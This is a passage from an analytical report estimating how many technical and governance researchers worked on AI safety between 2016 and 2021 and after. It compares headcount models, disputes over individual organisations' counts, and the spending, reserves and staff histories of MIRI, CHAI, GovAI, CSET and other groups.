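Readers also persuaded McAleese to lower the headcounts for MIRI from 15 to 10 and for CHAI from 30 to 25, since many people on CHAI's website did not do AI safety research. Todd was by then also using a figure of 300 technical researchers, but thought it more likely to be too high than too low.

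McAleese added 86 non-technical researchers, though readers disputed several rows in that list. The two lists total 363 people, which he rounded up to 400.

The 2022 headcount of 277 is too high for 2021, because six of the groups, with 40 researchers, only opened in 2022, and older groups were also hiring that year.

### Hilton's 400

Hilton used three methods to estimate how many full-time equivalents (FTE) were working directly on existential risk from AI. Each time, he separated technical work from governance and strategy.

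| Basis of the estimate | Technical (90% interval) | Governance (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch directory | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's model, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's list, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

He then took the geometric mean of each column, which for three numbers means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

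governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which rounds to 400, and three-quarters of it is technical. A geometric mean suits guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of two or three, because one very high guess raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. Ordinary averages would have given a sum of 458.

Even so, the total depends a good deal on Leech's model of university research. Hilton adjusted Leech's shares to exclude indirect work, but the result is still more than twice the lowest estimate, AI Watch's 196. Without Leech's model, the geometric means are 229 technical and 111 governance, or 340 people in total.

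The AI Watch estimate has the weakest data. Hilton looked up how many staff and researchers the directory listed at each organisation and judged how many worked directly on the problem. A reader of McAleese's post had checked the directory a few weeks earlier and found no entries for the independent researcher John Wentworth, Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center or GovAI. Hilton acknowledged that the directory could be missing organisations.

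The two totals of 400 are weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because the estimators used each other's work. McAleese compared his result with Hilton's earlier figure of 300 and found them roughly in line. Hilton then used McAleese's list as one of his three estimates.

Hilton's 90% interval for the total is 200 to 1,000. Taking the geometric means of the lower ends and of the upper ends in his table, then adding the two kinds of work, gives a similar interval of 146 to 1,083. This assumes that the three estimates all err in the same direction, which seems reasonable when they share data and definitions.

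The increase to 400 from his earlier figure of 300 isn't evidence of growth either, because he attributed it to a better estimate. His technical count rose from about 200 to about 300, while his governance count stayed at about 100. He spent three or four hours on the first estimate and about two days on the second. He didn't think more work was worthwhile, because the field would look highly neglected at either size.

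Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, such as operations. He based this on the ratio of staff to researchers in AI Watch, and his interval ran from 2 to 2,357. The lower end is impossible, as MIRI and CHAI alone would have had more than two support staff. An estimate of 800 implies nearly two support workers for each researcher, whereas Wiblin had suggested about one.

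### Working back from founding dates

McAleese's 2022 model assumes that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero people in its founding year to its size in 2022:

*n*(*t*) = *N* × (*t* − *f*) / (2022 − *f*)

Here *n*(*t*) is the number of researchers in year *t*, *N* is the number in 2022 and *f* is the founding year. For OpenAI, with 20 researchers in 2022 and a founding year of 2016, the formula gives 0 in 2016, 3.3 in 2017 and 16.7 in 2021. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals for all the organisations. The curve rises by 28% a year from 2000 onwards.

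The table behind this curve adds up to 237 researchers, 40 fewer than his main list. It has 50 people under "Alignment Forum", where the main list has 80 under "Other", and it omits four groups totaling 20 people. But it still uses the higher figures for MIRI and CHAI that readers had persuaded him to lower.

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses a longer list, with 604 FTE at active technical organisations, and a simpler model that assigns each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it opened. He confirmed this assumption when a reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, and he agreed that the model's figure for that year was too high. The fitted growth rate is 21% a year.

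Recomputing both models from the published tables gives these totals for technical researchers:

| Year | Straight-line growth, 2022 list | Constant size, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25 | 108 |
| 2017 | 39 | 110 |
| 2018 | 54 | 134 |
| 2019 | 80 | 134 |
| 2020 | 107 | 154 |
| 2021 | 137 | 264 |

The straight-line totals grow by about 40% a year between 2016 and 2021, compared with 28% for the fitted curve. The curve also has to fit the early 2000s, when MIRI and FHI were the only organisations in the table. McAleese has since described the old model as starting each organisation with one person instead of none. That would change the totals to 31 in 2016 and 142 in 2021, and the growth rate to 36% a year.

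The constant-size totals grow by 20% a year on average, but most of the increase comes in 2021, when nine new entries appear, including Anthropic with 40 people. The total doesn't change in 2019 because no organisation on the list opened that year.

McAleese said his later figures for the early years were so much higher because he had found more organisations and changed the growth assumption. Applying each assumption to each list separates the two effects. In the straight-line version of the 2025 list, each organisation reaches its listed size in 2025, or in 2024 if that was its last year.

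| List | Growth assumption | 2016 | 2021 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Straight line | 25 | 137 | 40% |
| 2022 | Constant size | 110 | 197 | 12% |
| 2025 | Straight line | 26 | 87 | 28% |
| 2025 | Constant size | 108 | 264 | 20% |

Whichever list is used, the 2016 estimate is about 25 people assuming straight-line growth and about 110 assuming constant size, so the extra organisations explain none of the increase. The growth rate for the period could be anywhere from 12% to 40% a year, and there are no direct observations of hiring to narrow that range.

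### Comparison with the staff of 2016

Farquhar's budget survey, republished by AI Impacts, has staff figures for three of these organisations at the end of 2016. The total below uses the upper end of his range for OpenAI, which matches the company's entry in his budget data.

| | Farquhar's figure | Straight-line growth | Constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 | 10.9 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 3–4 | 8 | 30 |
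| OpenAI | 0.5–1.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | about 12 | 19 | 55 |

The constant-size model's estimate is more than four times too high. Its worst entry is DeepMind, which it counts as having 30 safety researchers in both 2016 and 2010, the year the company was founded. This also makes the 21% growth rate too low, because the model's starting count of 50 people in 2010 includes those 30.

Straight-line growth does better, though it is still about 60% too high for these three. MIRI's entry would be 7.3, almost exactly right, if McAleese had used his revised figure of 10 researchers. The model's total of 25 for the whole field is also believable, given that Todd remembered about 30 technical researchers in 2017. But the total is partly right by luck, since the overestimates for DeepMind and MIRI offset the counts of zero for CHAI and OpenAI, which get nobody because the table gives 2016 as their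 founding year.

The same problem affects the straight-line figure for 2021. Anthropic and Redwood Research both opened that year, so the straight-line model counts no researchers at either. Redwood had ten people by October 2021, and Anthropic had about 15 alignment researchers by the following March. Adding these 25 people raises the total from 137 to about 160. Replacing the constant-size model's 40 people at Anthropic with 15 lowers its 2021 total from 264 to about 240. That is probably still too high, because it includes 38 people at MATS (the later name of SERI MATS) and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, which are both counted at their 2025 size in the year they opened.

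### Shrinking groups, closed groups and guessed dates

The straight-line model only allows an organisation to grow. It estimates that MIRI grew from 10.9 researchers in 2016 to 14.3 in 2021 and FHI from 6.5 to 9.4, although Leech thought both had declined between his 2020 count and 2022. The constant-size model shows a fall only when an organisation closes. If a team had 30 people in 2021 and 15 in 2025, the model would give it 15 in both years.

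The models therefore cannot be used to test whether the field grew between 2016 and 2021, because any upward curve in either chart mostly results from the model's assumption. The straight-line total has to rise every year, whatever happened, and the constant-size total has to rise or stay level until the first closure.

The 2025 list shows no group stopping work between 2016 and 2023. The first entries it ends are those for MIRI, FHI and a group at New York University, all in 2024, though MIRI didn't shut and reappears in the non-technical list as an advocacy organisation. The absence of earlier closures is unlikely to be true of the whole field, since FLI alone had paid for 33 small projects that were due to end around 2018. McAleese built his lists from organisations he could find in 2022 and 2025, so he could easily have missed groups that had dissolved by then.

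Leaving out groups that have since closed makes the early totals too low and makes growth look too fast. Assuming the surviving groups were always their later size has the opposite effect. In the constant-size model, the second error is clearly larger for 2016, since the model overcounts DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI alone by 43 people, more than all the technical researchers Todd remembered from 2017.

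Some founding dates are also doubtful. McAleese marked three dates in his 2022 table as rough guesses (those for the university groups of Sam Bowman, Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger), but thought the model was fairly robust to them. He guessed 2016 for Krueger's group, yet the State of AI Report described it as new in 2021. Moving the date to 2021 leaves the straight-line total for 2016 unchanged and lowers the 2021 total by only six, so McAleese was right about that model. The date matters more if group sizes are held constant, because removing the 15 people in Krueger's group on the 2025 list cuts the 2016 total from 108 to 93.

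The two lists also give different founding dates for some organisations. The first dates DeepMind to 2012 and Bowman's group to 2020, while the second dates them to 2010 and 2022. The "Alignment Forum" row, which represents independent researchers, treats the website as an organisation founded in 2018. The model therefore includes none of these researchers before 2018, and 37.5 of them in 2021.

### 1,100 people in 2025, and later figures

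The 2025 analysis counts 604 technical and about 500 non-technical FTE, or about 1,100 in total. Compared with the 277 technical researchers counted in 2022, 604 would mean growth of 30% a year. But about 118 of the 604 work at groups that already existed by 2022 but were not listed separately in the earlier count, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Without them, the growth rate is 21%. The true rate could be somewhere in between, because McAleese may have included a few of these people in his row for everyone else.

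His old model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025. He compared this with the 604 and reported an error of about 20%, but the longer list makes this a poor test. Without the 118 people, the prediction is almost exactly right, though that is also a coincidence, because the model fits individual organisations badly.

A researcher at CHAI objected that the analysis measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", which is smaller than the number working in the field. Many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. He expected the undercount from omitting them to be larger than the overcount from including staff at safety organisations who do other work. He also said that the analysis omitted many Chinese groups, including some that call their work AI safety, and that CHAI had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not 10.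 McAleese agreed with the main objection. He had found organisations using Google's AI search tool, Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites and estimated their size himself.

These objections also apply to the earlier years, but a correction that improves the 2025 figure can make the estimates for those years worse. For example, if CHAI's 18 FTE replaced the 10 in the list, the constant-size model would add eight people to every year since 2016, when CHAI had barely opened.

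In the meantime the 400 of 2022 had taken on a life of its own. *What happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety/governance" number*, a forum question from March 2024, places it two years too early. McAleese answered by carrying his total forward at 28% a year, which over 18 months gives:

400 × 1.28^1.5 ≈ 580

The 28% came from technical organisations alone, but he also applied it to governance. He suspected the real number was much higher, because AI safety in universities had probably grown faster than new EA organisations.

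Publication counts support that suspicion. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies papers accepted at machine-learning and AI ethics conferences and finds 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. The number of papers grew 38-fold, while the number of researchers grew about fourfold over the same years in the constant-size model and less than ninefold even in the straight-line version of the 2025 list. Specialists could have become more productive or started sending more of their work to conferences, but it's hard to explain the whole gap without many authors from outside the listed organisations.

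Output also grew faster than the modelled headcount before 2022. McAleese cited a systematic analysis of alignment research that found fewer than 20 new preprints and Alignment Forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. His straight-line headcount totals rise about sixfold over the same period. However, the forum didn't open until 2018, and its posts increased much faster than preprints, so some of the rise in output is work that researchers would previously have shared privately or not written up.

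80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says 1,100 is probably an undercount, for the same reason the CHAI researcher gave, and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from AGI. It gives no breakdown. The article also covers a wider set of risks than Hilton did, including small groups using AI to seize power, so its estimate shouldn't be compared directly with his estimate of 400.

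Figures from 2026 are informal. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the current number of researchers at 1,000 to 2,000 and uses 2,500 in its middle scenario to allow for growth. Its author later said that a current figure of around 2,000 came from conversations with several people. One commenter asked whether most of these researchers worked on product safety, which may have little to do with extinction. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people making sure AI is safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. A contributor to *PSA: almost nobody is working on alignment* also estimated a few hundred, counting only what he considered direct alignment research, such as methods for supervising AI systems and understanding how they generalise.

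## Counts of governance and policy researchers

Almost nobody counted governance researchers between 2016 and 2021. The most detailed estimate is McAleese's for 2022, which lists 86 non-technical researchers, with a range of 41 to 203. His readers disputed more than half of the rows in his list. Working back from his longer 2025 list gives about 253 people for 2021. The later list includes many people who study AI policy for reasons other than catastrophic risk, and some of the organisations on it did much of their hiring after 2021.

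### Why governance researchers are hard to count

A job title like "research fellow" or "policy analyst" doesn't show whether someone works on human extinction, facial recognition or export controls. McAleese trusted his non-technical list less than his technical one, partly because technical research has a clearer definition. His non-technical category included "meta-level work", such as his own post on the size of the field.

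The three estimates that Hilton combined for 2022 differ on the share of the field that worked on governance. It is 44% in the estimate based on the AI Watch directory, 23% in the one based on McAleese's list and 15% in the one based on Leech's model, which adds many technical academics.

Some of the disagreement is over whether to judge people by their motives or by the effects of their work. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which explains how Open Philanthropy chose its grants, Muehlhauser defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, laws, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society. Open Philanthropy cared most about "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and Muehlhauser thought that relatively few people in AI governance shared that focus. But Open Philanthropy would fund people with no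 interest in transformative AI if their work seemed likely to help. Hilton left out people working on related problems, such as preventing war between great powers, even if their work might indirectly reduce the risk from AI. An analyst of US-China rivalry could therefore qualify for an Open Philanthropy grant but be excluded from Hilton's count.

The broad definition includes many people. Lanteigne (2020), in *AI Governance in 2019, A Year in Review*, summarises a report by 50 experts from 44 institutions. McAleese's 2022 list names only 12 organisations.

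Some people also appear on more than one organisation's staff page. GovAI's annual report for 2020 lists a core team of nine researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. At least three of the affiliates worked at CSET, two at OpenAI and two at DeepMind. All three organisations have their own rows on McAleese's list, so adding up complete staff pages would count those seven people twice. GovAI has continued to list affiliates from other organisations, including SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which both have rows on the 2025 list.

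Even the core researchers did not spend all their time on AI. Of the 17 reports and academic papers that GovAI lists for 2020, four are about subjects other than AI, including the relationship between women's suffrage and war and ways to trace genetically engineered pathogens.

### Figures from the period

No estimate for governance researchers alone appears to have come out between 2016 and 2021. The nearest is Leech's guess in July 2020 that strategy and policy people made up about half of the field, or between 110 and 150 people.

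A survey from the following month gives a rough check on the size of the whole field. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports that the survey was sent to 135 prominent safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied. The recipients included independent researchers and staff at 12 named organisations, among them CSET, FHI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Since the survey went only to prominent people, 135 probably understates the total number of technical and governance researchers. If Leech's half applied here too, about 68 of the 135 worked on governance, but the published results don't include the actual number.

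For earlier years there are only descriptions. Carrick Flynn, who recruited for FHI, called AI strategy a "currently tiny field" in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a post he no longer endorses. He thought the field most needed people who could turn vast, vague questions into questions others could study, and that very few people were doing this full-time. He expected most people who wanted to join, even very talented ones, to have trouble contributing directly because there were too few clear research questions and too few organisations able to employ them. FHI alone had four operations jobs to fill.

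Interest in AI governance research is a poor guide to the number of researchers. When GovAI started a summer fellowship in 2019, more than 250 people applied and five got places. If each fellow stayed for three months, the programme added the equivalent of 1.25 full-time researchers that year.

### GovAI, CSET and the other groups

GovAI has the best staff records for these years. It grew out of Dafoe's largely unpaid team at Yale. FHI announced a Governance of AI Program in the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors, and the group began calling itself a centre in 2018. Counting staff only from 2018 therefore leaves out people who were already doing the work, some of them for two years.

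The size of the group in 2018 is also unclear. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe said that "almost a dozen of us" were working on governance, but GovAI ended the year with five full-time researchers and two project managers (1.5 FTE combined). Dafoe's count most likely included affiliates and people with other jobs, so the team probably had not shrunk by half. Ben Garfinkel, for example, says in *Fireside chat AI governance* that he spent about a year as a research assistant there while also working for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

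GovAI reported that its core team had seven researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020. The team grew by about 34% a year from 2018, but that was only two more people each year. Including affiliates and collaborators, the totals would be 23 in 2019 and 30 in 2020.

Dafoe had expected the wider field to grow too. He told Wiblin and Harris that several people at a conference in Asilomar, California, had likened the state of AI strategy to that of technical safety two years before, and that he thought AI strategy would probably have a much more substantial research community within another two years. CSET opened in 2019. McAleese's 2025 list dates the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to 2019, the Chinese group Concordia AI to 2020 and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance to 2021.

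However, new organisations didn't always add new people to the field. Flynn moved from FHI to CSET. Helen Toner, who helped build CSET, had worked at Open Philanthropy, according to *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*.

### The 86 people on the 2022 list

McAleese first listed 93 non-technical researchers. One reader argued for about 55, mainly because CSET did not focus on AI safety and several other centres had only a few relevant staff. McAleese logged most of his edits in the comments, so readers can reconstruct the changes.

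| | First version | Final version | Reader's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | 10 | a few |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | removed | 0 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | removed | 0 |
| GoodAI | 10 | moved to technical list | at most a few |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 4 | about 3 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | 4 | a few, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
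| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | 3 | see row above |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 4 | at most a few |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 | |
| DeepMind | 5 | 10 | |
| Rethink Priorities | | 8 | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | | 5 | about 5 |
| Everyone else | | 10 | about 4 |
| GovAI, Center on Long-Term Risk and AI Impacts | 18 | 18 | |
| Total | 93 | 86 | about 55 |

McAleese removed 40 people, more than two-fifths of the original list, and added 33, so the total fell by only seven. Ten of the 40 were GoodAI's researchers, whom he moved to the technical list, so moving them did not change his total for the whole field.

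McAleese counted fewer researchers at the two Cambridge centres than their staff pages listed. The Leverhulme Centre listed seven senior research fellows and 14 research fellows, but many of them also worked elsewhere. McAleese first cut its entry to five. The reader replied that, of the five people on the relevant page, one was already in the count for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and another did not seem to focus on safety. McAleese then settled on four. At the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he counted the three full-time researchers but not the four affiliates.

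McAleese found five people working on AI policy at the Future of Life Institute, while one reader found about two whom the institute described as researchers. Both counts could be right, since the institute did a lot of advocacy. The count for AI Impacts stayed at three after another reader said it had exactly five people, because its website showed two researchers and two support staff.

McAleese had much less evidence for the company rows. He doubled OpenAI's entry after a reader said it had more than five non-technical researchers, and doubled DeepMind's without giving a reason. The range for each company is one to 20, so almost a quarter of the total of 86 is little more than a guess. The "everyone else" row has a clearer basis. McAleese found about 45 Google Scholar profiles with the label "AI governance", of which about eight belonged to people outside the listed organisations. The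 figure of eight for Rethink Priorities came from a comment about its AI governance team. Open Philanthropy had contracted the organisation to research the subject.

The gap between 55 and 86 overstates the remaining disagreement, because the reader suggested 55 before McAleese added the "everyone else" row and raised the company rows. If "a few" means three, applying the reader's remaining objections to the final list gives about 67. Seven of the 19 people removed are from CSET.

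### Who counts at CSET

McAleese found that CSET had a core group of about five researchers and another 20 to 30 people. He kept his estimate of 10 for CSET, partly because the core group seemed very productive. That is a weak reason, because a team of five is still five full-time equivalents however much it publishes. One reader had heard from someone he trusted that well under 10 of CSET's researchers focused on safety.

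The next table shows what happens to the total under each choice. The last column uses the reader's figures for the other organisations.

| Who counts at CSET | People at CSET | Total on McAleese's list | Total with the reader's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 76 | 64 |
| A few people | 3 | 79 | 67 |
| The core group | 5 | 81 | 69 |
| McAleese's estimate | 10 | 86 | 74 |
| Everyone | 25–35 | 101–111 | 89–99 |

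Counting everyone at CSET instead of nobody raises McAleese's total by between a third and almost a half. CSET has the widest range of any organisation on the list, and its upper limit of 40 accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the total estimate of 86 and the total's upper limit of 203.

The case for counting few of CSET's staff is based on their publications, many of which cover ordinary national security subjects. GovAI lists two CSET reports from 2019 on attracting and keeping AI workers in the United States, and its report for 2020 lists CSET papers on military data and on skilled workers for the chip industry. McAleese thought only about half of the 20 or more CSET publications he found for 2022 concerned AI governance, and work on AI governance may not concern catastrophe. Definitions also complicate counts of the whole AI workforce, for which CSET's *US AI Workforce*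 compares estimates ranging from 22,000 researchers with doctorates to more than 700,000 people skilled in machine learning.

On the other side, Open Philanthropy paid for CSET's advice to governments because it thought the advice could affect how transformative AI turned out. Muehlhauser suspected that CSET's newsletter, along with other work such as studies of chip supply chains and the AI workforce, had improved the odds of a good outcome, whatever the motives behind it, though each piece had presumably helped only a little.

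If the aim is to count people who work on catastrophic risk, three to five people at CSET is easier to defend than 10. A count of the people Open Philanthropy was supporting in the hope of reducing that risk could reasonably include all 25 to 35. The choice also affects the estimate of growth, because CSET did not exist before 2019. Counting everyone there would add 25 to 35 people between 2018 and 2022, several times the four researchers that GovAI added to its core team between 2018 and 2020.

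### Working back from the 2025 list

McAleese's 2025 list has 489 non-technical FTE at 45 organisations. His constant-size model, which keeps every organisation at its 2025 size, gives these totals:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 114 | 182 | 212 | 227 | 253 |

The total for 2021 is almost three times the 86 people he had counted in 2022. Ten organisations that existed by 2021 but were not on the 2022 list add 107 people. The 11 organisations that existed by 2021 and are on both lists add another 74, because they have 72 people on the 2022 list and 146 on the later one. The remaining 14 people on the 2022 list were at Epoch AI, which opened that year, or in the "everyone else" row.

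Much of the 107 comes from a wider definition. The count includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study how AI affects society today. But a few of the 10 organisations, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, fit the narrower definition, so the 2022 list probably left out some people who belonged on it.

Most of the increase at the organisations on both lists came from GovAI, which grew from 10 people to 40, and the Leverhulme Centre, which grew from 4 to 25. GovAI's annual reports show that the constant-size model gives far too high a count for GovAI and that the straight-line model fits much better.

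| | GovAI's core researchers | Straight-line growth | Constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| 2019 | 7 | 6 | 40 |
| 2020 | 9 | 11 | 40 |

GovAI must have done most of its hiring later. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.5 million over two years for its research and a programme to bring new people into the field. The number of Google Scholar profiles labelled "AI governance" also rose from about 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

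The increase at the Leverhulme Centre has more to do with definitions. A researcher there objected that its 25 people work on a very broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter do work relevant to governing transformative AI. That would be about six people, close to the four on the 2022 list. He expected the same problem at other broad groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had guessed the share of each organisation's staff working on AI safety and might have guessed too high in some cases.

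Counting nine people at GovAI and six at the Leverhulme Centre reduces the count from 146 to 96. The two lists then differ by 24 people at the organisations they share, mostly because the later list has 10 more people each at CSET and Open Philanthropy.

The 2022 list is a better starting point for estimating how many governance researchers worked on catastrophic risk in 2021. It has 82 people excluding Epoch AI, or 64 with the reader's changes. Some of them joined during 2022, so the 2021 total was probably between 60 and 80.

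There is no comparable figure for 2016, and the only staff series from the period, GovAI's, begins in 2018. The constant-size model gives 84 people, while straight-line growth gives 12 in 2016 and 109 in 2021. Governance research grew threefold in the constant-size model and ninefold in the straight-line model.

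## Staff, budgets and publications at individual organisations

A total for the whole field can rise because an estimator finds another group or widens a definition. Figures from one organisation over several years are a safer guide to growth, since they cover much the same kind of work each year. MIRI, CHAI and three smaller groups gave donors spending figures for every year from 2018 to 2021. The smaller groups are Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that tests ways of splitting hard questions into parts that people can check; AI Impacts, which mostly studies how fast AI may progress; and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which also works on nuclear war and asteroids. FHI kept its finances private, so its row is nearly empty.

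### Spending and reserves

Spending in millions of dollars was as follows.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.75 | 2.10 | 3.75 | 6.05 | 7.50 | about 7.50 |
| CHAI | | | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Ought | | | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| AI Impacts | | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GCRI | | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| FHI (AI work only) | 0.70 | | | | | |
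| Total without FHI | | | 5.93 | 9.82 | 10.93 | 10.81 |

The 2016 figures for MIRI and FHI are budgets from Farquhar's survey. Ought opened in 2018. It first put its 2019 spending at $1.0 million and later revised the figure to $1.2 million.

The five organisations' combined spending rose by 66% in 2019 and 11% in 2020, then fell by 1% in 2021. Without MIRI, it fell by 12% between 2019 and 2021. By contrast, awards in the grant databases more than quadrupled in 2021, though much of that money had not yet paid for any work.

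The pandemic explains part of the stall. CHAI had planned to spend $2.15 million in 2020 and $2.2 million in 2021, but fell short in both years and blamed the pandemic. Ought spent less than half of the $2.5 million it had planned for 2020, because it hired slowly and ended its experiments with human participants. Two groups outside the table also cut their spending in 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk from $1.4 million to $1.1 million and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university groups such as CHAI and FHI, from $3.5 million to $3.1 million.

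Lower spending does not always mean fewer researchers. CHAI's lower spending may be mostly due to cancelled travel and workshops, which saves money without reducing staff. Ought's slow hiring is a clearer sign that it had less capacity than planned.

The organisations' savings grew. The next table gives their cash and pledged funding at the end of each year, in millions of dollars. AI Impacts is missing because it has figures only for 2018 (just over $0.4 million) and 2021 ($0.34 million).

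| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 9.35 | 13.38 | about 30 |
| CHAI | 4.65 | 3.89 | about 11 |
| Ought | 1.80 | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| GCRI | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total | 16.11 | 20.97 | 45.40 |

Reserves at CHAI and MIRI more than doubled in 2021, while spending stayed flat. CHAI's $11 million would have lasted almost nine years at its 2021 rate of spending, though it planned to spend faster and its largest grant was meant to last five years. MIRI had enough for four years, mainly because of the cryptocurrency gifts. By the end of 2021, both organisations could afford a much larger staff.

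### Whether the cliff of 2018 came

None of the organisations with yearly figures experienced the funding cliff that Farquhar had feared for 2018. MIRI had already received a number of donations from cryptocurrency gains in 2017, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, and Open Philanthropy had awarded it $3.75 million over three years. In summer 2018, MIRI (2018) announced $1.7 million in major donations and grants, including $1 million through a fund for Canadian supporters. MIRI (2018) told donors in its winter appeal that it had raised about $4.3 million that year by 25 November, compared with expected spending of $3.5 million. It also held about a year and a half of reserves.

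FHI had more reason to worry, because FLI funded the Strategic AI Research Centre at about $0.5 million a year. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety. That is about $4.5 million a year, or nine times the centre's FLI funding.

This grant also casts doubt on the apparent collapse in awards that year. The series built from grant databases has only $4.3 million for 2018, so most or all of FHI's $13.4 million must be missing from it, perhaps because Open Philanthropy filed the grant under a different cause. Adding the grant would bring the 2018 total to $17.7 million, more than the $13.2 million awarded in 2017 outside the OpenAI grant. Some of FHI's money paid for work on other risks, but adding only half of the grant would still bring the total to $11.0 million. Similar grants may be missing from other years, so this correction is stronger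 evidence against a collapse in 2018 than for any particular growth rate.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had grants that were due to run out in 2019. But its spending across all risks rose slightly, from £789,000 in the 2017–18 financial year to £801,000 in 2018–19 and £854,000 in 2019–20, and by the end of 2019 it had some funding until 2024. GCRI lost income earlier, when its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended, and it spent only about $117,000 in 2017. In 2018 it had one full-time researcher, and that December it received a single gift of $250,000, which was more than it spent that year.

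The figures do not cover the university researchers with small FLI grants. Even if all of them had stopped their work, the field would have lost about $1.9 million a year, while the five organisations in the table increased their spending by $3.9 million in 2019 alone. Total spending therefore probably kept growing, but some of the work may have shifted from universities to nonprofits, which would matter to anyone who hoped FLI's grants would make AI safety an ordinary academic subject.

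### MIRI's expansion and retreat

MIRI has the longest run of staff figures. At the end of 2017 it planned to hire about ten research staff in two years. Finding suitable people was a bigger obstacle than money. MIRI (2017) calculated that $625,000 from its winter appeal would pay for the first year of growth and $850,000 for both years, and it had already reached the lower target. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counted only three additions since the plan began, and lowered the forecast to six to eight by the end of 2019.

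Hiring then sped up. MIRI (2019) reported in December that it had eight more research staff than two years earlier, and that another hire would bring the team to 20 in February 2020. That implies a team of 11 at the end of 2017 and 19 at the end of 2019.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff at the end of the year | 7 | 11 | about 14 | 19 |
| Average over the year | | 9 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
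| Spending ($m) | 1.75 | 2.10 | 3.75 | 6.05 |
| Spending per researcher | | $233,000 | $300,000 | $367,000 |

Between 2017 and 2019, MIRI's spending almost tripled, but its average number of research staff grew by only about 80%. Spending per researcher therefore rose. This includes spending on support staff and events, such as the eight recruitment workshops of 2019. The staff figures may slightly overstate early growth, because MIRI was starting an engineering team and the later totals include engineers.

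Most of MIRI's recruits in these years whose backgrounds are known were new to AI safety, so its growth mostly added people to the field. Buck Shlegeris had been a software engineer at PayPal, Edward Kmett was a well-known developer of the Haskell programming language, and Seraphina Nix was finishing a degree in mathematics. Jeremy Schlatter had worked at OpenAI, but on projects such as a bot that played a video game. Rafe Kennedy was an exception and had already been researching existential risk independently.

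MIRI expected to add about ten more staff by the end of 2021, but in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) it announced that its main line of research since 2017 had "largely failed". The research aimed to find foundations for building AI that people could reliably direct, without relying on gradient descent, the repeated adjustment by which neural networks learn. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that he and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. He wasn't sure whether the theory was wrong, the problem too hard or the execution poor. Part of the problem was that the work was slow, and he thought advanced AI might arrive before it could be useful.

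Some of the MIRI staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to new experiments. By the end of 2021 most of the engineers had gone. McAleese counted ten researchers at MIRI in 2022, half as many as in February 2020. People close to MIRI thought its public staff list was incomplete, so the fall may have been a little smaller, but it is too large to be explained by differences in counting alone.

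MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2020, more than in any earlier year, partly because it moved researchers out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It spent about the same in 2021. If ten researchers remained for most of that year, it spent about $750,000 per researcher. MIRI (2024) said it had scaled back its research ambitions in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy.

Between 2016 and 2021, MIRI nearly tripled in size and then lost much of that gain. McAleese's straight-line model cannot show the decline, and it gives MIRI 13 researchers in 2019, when the actual number was 19.

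### The hiring freeze at FHI

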